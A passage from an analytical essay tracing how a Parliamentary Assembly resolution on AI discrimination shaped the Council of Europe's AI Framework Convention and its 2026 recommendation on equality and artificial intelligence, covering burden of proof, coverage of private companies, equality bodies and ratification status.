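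Article 14 limits these rights to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights and to decisions that a system at least "substantially informed", and each state interprets both phrases. The explanatory report also permits exceptions for important public interests, so a welfare office might argue that disclosure would help people cheat. The woman would still have a reasonable chance of showing that she had not committed fraud. She would find it harder to show that the system discriminated against people from her neighbourhood or ethnic group, because she would need to know how it had treated others, and Article 14 does not expressly entitle her to that information.

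A second woman applies for a job at a private company and is rejected by a recruiting tool that, like Amazon's, learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. Her protection under the convention depends on how her government chooses to regulate private uses of AI. Article 3 requires each state to "address" the risks from these uses and to declare how it will do so. The state can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which include everything the first woman relied on, or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report says that these may include administrative and voluntary measures and need not involve new legislation.

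Three declarations, reproduced in full in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), show how much this could matter. Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, so the applicant could expect much the same protection there as the welfare claimant. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. There she could not count on receiving the information described in Article 14 and would have to rely mainly on national antidiscrimination law.

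The EU declared that it would apply the same chapters to private actors through its AI Act, a regulation it adopted in 2024, and added that other EU law may also contribute. An applicant in an EU country would already have the shared burden of proof that Lacroix wanted, under the equality directives rather than the treaty.

Neither woman could take her case to an international body under the treaty itself. Its follow-up mechanism is a Conference of the Parties, where governments report on what they have done and discuss problems. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's principles could still guide the development of human rights standards. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 might indirectly help a claimant before that court, if her state belongs to the Council of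 Europe.

### Resolution 2343 and the Assembly's opinion

The explanatory report does not name Lacroix or his report, but it cites Resolution 2343 and Recommendation 2183 by number in a footnote to a list of documents that the negotiators "took into account". This is a clearer acknowledgement than CAHAI gave, since its feasibility study cited neither text.

Even so, the footnote is weak evidence of the resolution's influence, because it doesn't link the resolution to any particular provision. It covers the Assembly's texts from all seven of its AI reports of October 2020, including those on autonomous vehicles and brain-computer interfaces, neither of which has its own article in the treaty. It also lists work by the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. In the commentary on Article 10, where a reference to Resolution 2343 would have been most natural, the drafters cited human rights treaties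 and EU directives instead.

The Assembly had another chance to press its demands before the ministers adopted the treaty. It debated the text on 18 April 2024, with a report by Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir from its legal affairs committee, and adopted Opinion 303, PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). The opinion cites Resolution 2343 among the Assembly's earlier work. The Assembly was fairly satisfied on equality. It found most of the ethical principles from its 2020 reports in the treaty, but thought that some, including equality and non-discrimination, could have been individual rights instead of general principles.

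The Assembly was much more critical of the treaty's treatment of private companies. It regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally and called this "a significant loophole", because private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. It also considered the rule inconsistent with its own earlier position and with those of CAHAI and the Commissioner for Human Rights. It "strongly" called on all member states to declare, when they ratified, that Chapters II to VI would apply fully to private actors. It asked them to report on this to the Conference of the Parties, and asked the Conference to review each state's compliance.

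In its April 2024 opinion, the Assembly proposed eleven amendments, none of which concerned Article 10, the burden of proof or discrimination by association. Two were close to Lacroix's other demands. One would have given oversight bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints. The other would have added an article inviting national parliaments to take part in reviewing how states implement the treaty, but the ministers did not add it.

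### Equinet's objection and the case for general wording

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, had complained a month earlier. It represented 48 national authorities in 38 countries and had taken part in the negotiations. On 15 March 2024, the day after CAI's last plenary meeting ended, Equinet (2024) wrote that "critical elements, already agreed upon in CAHAI" and approved by the ministers were missing from the final text.

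Equinet's strongest example was the private sector. CAHAI had wanted the treaty's principles to apply to both public and private uses of AI, and Equinet pointed out that national and EU law already forbid private companies to discriminate. A treaty that let states choose whether to apply those principles to private uses was out of step with that law. Equinet also objected to the broad exception for national security and the lack of clear criteria for banning the most harmful uses of AI. It wanted affected people to be regularly involved and to have an effective way to contest AI decisions, with independent oversight at both European and national level.

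Some of these objections are weaker. Article 14 does deal with contesting decisions, and Article 26 does require independent oversight within each country, so Equinet must be objecting that these provisions are not strong enough or that there is no European overseer. Equinet also seems to have overstated what the ministers had approved. According to the explanatory report, they had only "taken note" of CAHAI's outline before giving CAI its instructions. Like the Assembly, Equinet did not complain about the burden of proof.

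The case for general wording goes back to 2020, when CAHAI described the advantages of a framework convention. The argument was that detailed rules might be premature while the technology was changing quickly, that they might obstruct innovation, and that fewer states would agree to them. The Assembly accepted part of this argument in its opinion, recognising that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions. It expected further instruments to supply the detail, as the 2026 recommendation on equality and AI later did in non-binding form. Stoyanova adds that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker, since a state must still ensure that its use of AI is consistent with human rights law.

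This is a good argument for Article 10, because a detailed definition of discrimination would have been hard to agree with eleven non-member states. It is less convincing for Article 3, because CAI could have kept the principles general and still applied them to companies, as one option in its December draft would have done. Letting states choose unspecified measures instead may have won more signatures, but it leaves the applicant screened by the recruiting tool less protected.

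### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, according to Overheid.nl, 20 states and the EU had signed it. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, so the general wording did attract countries from outside Europe.

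Ratification has been much slower. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). No state had ratified by October, and the treaty was still not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it does not count towards those three. They will probably have to be countries outside the EU, because no EU country has signed separately.

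Ratification by the EU is unlikely to change much for victims of discrimination there. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission described the treaty's equality principle as fully consistent with existing EU law and planned to implement the treaty only through the AI Act and other EU legislation. The treaty could make more of a difference in countries with weaker antidiscrimination law, but none of them has ratified it yet.

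## The 2026 recommendation on equality and artificial intelligence

From 2021, the Council of Europe's equality committees prepared a text on AI and discrimination, separate from the treaty, which the Committee of Ministers adopted as a recommendation in March 2026. Its early preparation is more directly linked to Lacroix's report than the treaty's, because one of the first documents is a comment on the recommendation that the Assembly had adopted from his report.

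### From a comment to a planned text

The comment came from the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI), where governments work together on equality. The Council of Europe's *Observations of the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021) is dated 8 January 2021, three weeks after CAHAI finished its feasibility study. CDADI welcomed Recommendation 2183 and agreed that governments should deal with the problem promptly. But for the analysis it used Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study, which it described as a basis for work on discrimination in this field.

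CDADI put most emphasis on equality bodies. It wanted them to investigate cases, advise victims, go to court, and warn the public and organisations that use AI about the risks. Lacroix had also wanted stronger equality bodies, but CDADI attributed the point to Zuiderveen Borgesius. It ended by promising to contribute to CAHAI's work and, more vaguely, to "consider possible future work of its own".

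The plan was firmer five months later, when the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH) discussed the Assembly's recommendation in mid-June. In the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2183(2020)* (2021), the committee took note of Resolution 2343 "with interest" and reported that CDADI's work plan for 2022 and 2023 included preparing a "sectoral instrument" on AI, non-discrimination and equality. It also proposed postponing its own idea for a handbook on human rights and AI, to avoid duplicating other committees' work.

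This sequence suggests that the Assembly's recommendation may have prompted CDADI to act, but does not prove it, since neither committee gave the recommendation as the reason for the plan. The Council of Europe was also moving towards a general treaty supplemented by texts for particular sectors, so CDADI had reason to prepare such a text anyway.

The ministers were more hesitant. Their provisional plan, the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence, Equality and Discrimination* (2021), was for a group of experts to work on a "possible specific legal instrument" in 2024 and 2025, depending on the results of a study.

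### The study by Bartoletti and Xenidis

CDADI and the Gender Equality Commission (GEC) commissioned the study from Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the technology company Wipro, and Raphaële Xenidis, a legal scholar at Sciences Po. Their *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2023) opens with two of Lacroix's examples, Amazon's recruiting tool and the Apple Card, but cites newspaper and agency reports for them. It adds the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a biased self-learning algorithm to look for fraud, harming thousands of people.

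Many of Bartoletti and Xenidis's proposals concern proof. They wanted states to consider changing their rules of evidence to create a "fairer, more balanced burden of proof", and to develop collective legal action. They also suggested that states consider making organisations that use AI publish statistics on its effects. Such statistics would help a woman rejected by a recruiting tool more than an explanation of her own case would, because she could see how the tool had treated other women.

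Bartoletti and Xenidis also found the definition of discrimination too uncertain. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. They wanted states to make clear that it covers intersectional discrimination and discrimination by proxy, which they considered the two forms that algorithms are most likely to produce.

Their boldest proposal relies on positive obligations, the principle in the European Court of Human Rights' case law that a state must sometimes actively protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. Bartoletti and Xenidis wanted states to use this principle to require AI providers and users to take reasonable steps against discrimination. States might even require AI companies to adopt an equality strategy. The Assembly had put much less pressure on companies in Resolution 2343.

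Bartoletti and Xenidis advised the ministers to put these ideas into a recommendation and have a committee of experts draft it. The ministers had provisionally planned such a committee two years earlier, and the study was meant to support its work.

### The committee of experts

The ministers' final instructions are in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ministers dropped the vaguer term "legal instrument" and asked the committee, known as GEC/ADI-AI, to draft a recommendation by the end of 2025. They told it to work from the study and the results of CAI's negotiations, but did not mention the Assembly's resolutions.

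GEC/ADI-AI had eight members from governments and six independent experts, with one vote each. Three of the experts, Bartoletti, Xenidis and Zuiderveen Borgesius, had written the Council of Europe's studies of the subject and could argue for their proposals in person. Another, Nele Roekens, worked for Unia, the Belgian equality body.

The Assembly could attend the meetings without a vote. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 1st meeting* (2024), Mireille Clapot, a French member of the Assembly's equality committee, and Carolina Lasén Díaz, the committee's secretary, attended the first meeting. Lacroix had written his report for this committee. Lasén Díaz also attended the meetings of September 2024 and October 2025, so she could have passed on his demands. However, the minutes of these meetings record no proposal from the Assembly and do not mention Resolution 2343. In October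 2025, the Assembly's representatives told the experts about a new resolution on AI and migration and a forthcoming report on AI and gender equality.

The meeting reports show where some of the text came from. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 2nd meeting* (2024) records that participants wanted clearer references to remedies and a text broad enough to cover proxy discrimination, but also wanted to leave states "sufficient flexibility". The Council of Europe's *Report of the 3rd meeting* (2025) records that the experts revised the chapter on oversight bodies to make it more consistent with the EU's directives on standards for equality bodies. Those directives are a better-documented source for the chapter than anything Lacroix wrote.

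The experts then held a public consultation until 28 April 2025. In the consultation draft, the Council of Europe's *Projet de Recommandation du Comité des Ministres sur l’égalité et l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), states were to ensure that public and private providers and users of AI took appropriate measures to promote equality. The final text recommends only that states "encourage" them to do so. Under the draft, governments were also to report on their progress after five years and regularly after that, but the final text has no such deadline.

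By contrast, the Council of Europe's *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025) shows that in October 2025 the experts added a paragraph on public registers of AI systems, which Lacroix and Cilevičs had both requested five years earlier. The minutes do not record who proposed the paragraph. At the same meeting, the experts accepted Germany's request to exempt activities that directly concern national security.

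### What the ministers recommended

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on 4 March 2026. Its 39-paragraph appendix contains nearly all of the detailed advice to member states.

Under the recommendation, states should apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift of the burden of proof. The paragraph is awkwardly punctuated, but this seems meant especially for cases where a victim alleges that the provider or user of a system did nothing to prevent bias, or where an organisation has failed to disclose information it was obliged to disclose. Suppose a company never checked its recruiting tool for bias and then withheld information it was obliged to give a rejected applicant. Her state could make the company prove that it had not discriminated, but a state that kept its current rules would also be following the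 recommendation.

The recommendation's advice on remedies is more extensive than Lacroix's. The ministers want accessible courts or complaints procedures, sanctions that deter discrimination, and compensation that covers non-financial harm. They encourage free legal aid and fast interim decisions in urgent cases, and ask states to consider collective legal action. States may also look into strict liability, under which a company would have to pay for discrimination caused by its system even if the company was not at fault. If a use of AI fails to respect equality, states should assess whether to suspend or ban it.

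The recommendation has a chapter on equality bodies. States should ensure that these bodies have enough staff, money, technical resources and independence, and, where appropriate in the national context, the power to bring cases in a victim's name or their own. The ministers ask states only to consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information and test AI systems, so a body could have the money to investigate a welfare algorithm but no legal right to examine it.

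Impact assessments should take place before deployment and repeatedly afterwards, with specific attention to equality. The ministers "strongly encourage" continuous testing and audits by companies and public authorities, but do not ask states to make either compulsory.

It is much harder for governments to exclude private companies under the recommendation than under the treaty. The ministers recommend that states make both public and private organisations comply with their human rights obligations, and that these organisations document their systems and explain to the people affected what role AI played in a decision. These duties may vary with the risk, but the recommendation has no equivalent to the option in Article 3 of the treaty, which lets a government choose other measures for the whole private sector.

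The table compares the appendix with Lacroix's demands and with the treaty.

| | Demand | Paragraphs | What the ministers recommend | Compared with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide antidiscrimination law | 2, 4 | Action against all forms of discrimination, with an open list of grounds | Adds proxy and intersectional discrimination |
| 2 | Shared burden of proof | 25 | Existing rules, or new ones that may shift the burden | Not in the treaty |
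| 3 | Stronger equality bodies | 19, 33–37 | Resources and a role in court; rights to test systems only for consideration | The treaty does not name equality bodies |
| 4 | Testing and impact assessment | 20 | Assessments throughout a system's life; testing and audits encouraged | Similar, but more specific on equality |
| 5 | Notice to parliament, public register | 16, 29 | Registers at least for consideration; parliamentary oversight, but no notice of new systems | Neither is in the treaty |
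| 6 | Diversity | 10, 30 | Encouragement for diverse AI teams | The treaty covers only digital skills |
| 7 | Private as well as public uses | 9, 15, 20 | Many of the same measures for both | No general choice to treat companies differently |
| 8 | International standards | The whole text | A non-binding standard for all 46 member states | The treaty is binding |

The register would be wider than the one in Resolution 2343, because it could include private systems that significantly affect human rights. But the request is weaker, since a state need only consider creating a register.

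The recommendation still omits discrimination by association. The ministers' list of grounds includes "association with a national minority", but the French draft makes clear that this means belonging to one. Lacroix's example of someone who loses an offer after reading about a religion online would probably be covered as discrimination either on a "perceived" characteristic or by proxy. A company's rejection of someone because of their partner's ethnic origin would be harder to cover. The text does not name indirect discrimination either. The experts had concluded that proxy discrimination could be direct or indirect and chose broad language to cover both.

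The recommendation therefore includes two of the three demands most useful for tracing Lacroix's influence, both of which CAI had left out of the treaty's articles. But the wording is not his, since Lacroix took the ordinary shared burden of proof from the EU's directives, while the ministers link the shift in the burden to a failure to prevent bias or disclose information. In the study that the experts were told to use, Bartoletti and Xenidis had proposed reforming the rules of evidence. About six months after publishing it, they joined the committee that drafted the recommendation.

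### Resolution 2343 and the recommendation's sources

The recommendation does not cite Resolution 2343 in its preamble or appendix, and the preamble of the consultation draft did not cite it either. The ministers refer to the Framework Convention and other treaties by name, but to other existing standards and recommendations only in general terms.

This omission is weak evidence against Lacroix's influence. In September 2024 the experts agreed to put the sources behind each recommendation in an explanatory memorandum, so one would not expect a full list in the preamble. The Council of Europe's *Decisions CM/Del/Dec(2026)1552/4.2* (2026) records that the ministers adopted the recommendation but only "took note of" the memorandum. Like the treaty's footnote, a reference to Resolution 2343 in the memorandum would be little evidence of influence unless the drafters had tied it to a particular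 proposal.

### What a non-binding text can do

A victim of discrimination cannot sue a government for ignoring the recommendation. Under the Council of Europe's Statute, the ministers may ask governments what they have done about it, but cannot penalise those that have done nothing. Under the recommendation, states should review their progress "at regular intervals", but there is no deadline, so a government could put the review off for years.

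The recommendation has some advantages over the treaty. It needed no ratification and has applied to all 46 member states since the ministers adopted it. Because nobody can enforce it, governments could accept more detail. The recommendation may be most useful to people who already want to change national law. An equality body asking for technical staff, for example, can point out that its government agreed to provide them. The European Court of Human Rights also sometimes refers to the ministers' recommendations when it interprets the Convention.

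The European Commission proposed a formal EU position on the draft in September 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/…* (2025) is based on a treaty provision for international acts that have legal effects, so EU lawyers apparently thought that even a non-binding text could affect how EU law develops.

### Guidance for equality bodies

The most practical work so far is the Council of Europe's *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, which are meant for equality bodies. *European Guidelines Aim to Help Equality Bodies Address AI-Driven Discrimination* (Werner, 2026) reported on them on 27 February, five days before the ministers adopted the recommendation, so they are not strictly a result of it. The Council of Europe and the EU both supported the work.

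The guidelines explain how equality bodies and other human rights institutions can use the EU's AI Act against discrimination. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators*, they cover public uses of AI in welfare, recruitment, migration, education and policing, and how to monitor practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. An equality body faced with another system like SyRI could use them to work out its powers. They will be less useful in member states outside the EU, where the Act is not national law.

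A companion report from the Council of Europe covers gaps in legal protection, including poor transparency, limited access to justice and restrictions on collecting the data needed to detect discrimination. It has separate summaries on public administration in Belgium, Finland and Portugal, and both publications are available in those countries' main languages. CDADI also plans to collect examples of good national practice under its 2024–2027 mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*. These could show other governments how to set up a register or give an equality body access to an AI system, but those governments would still have to provide the money and legal powers.
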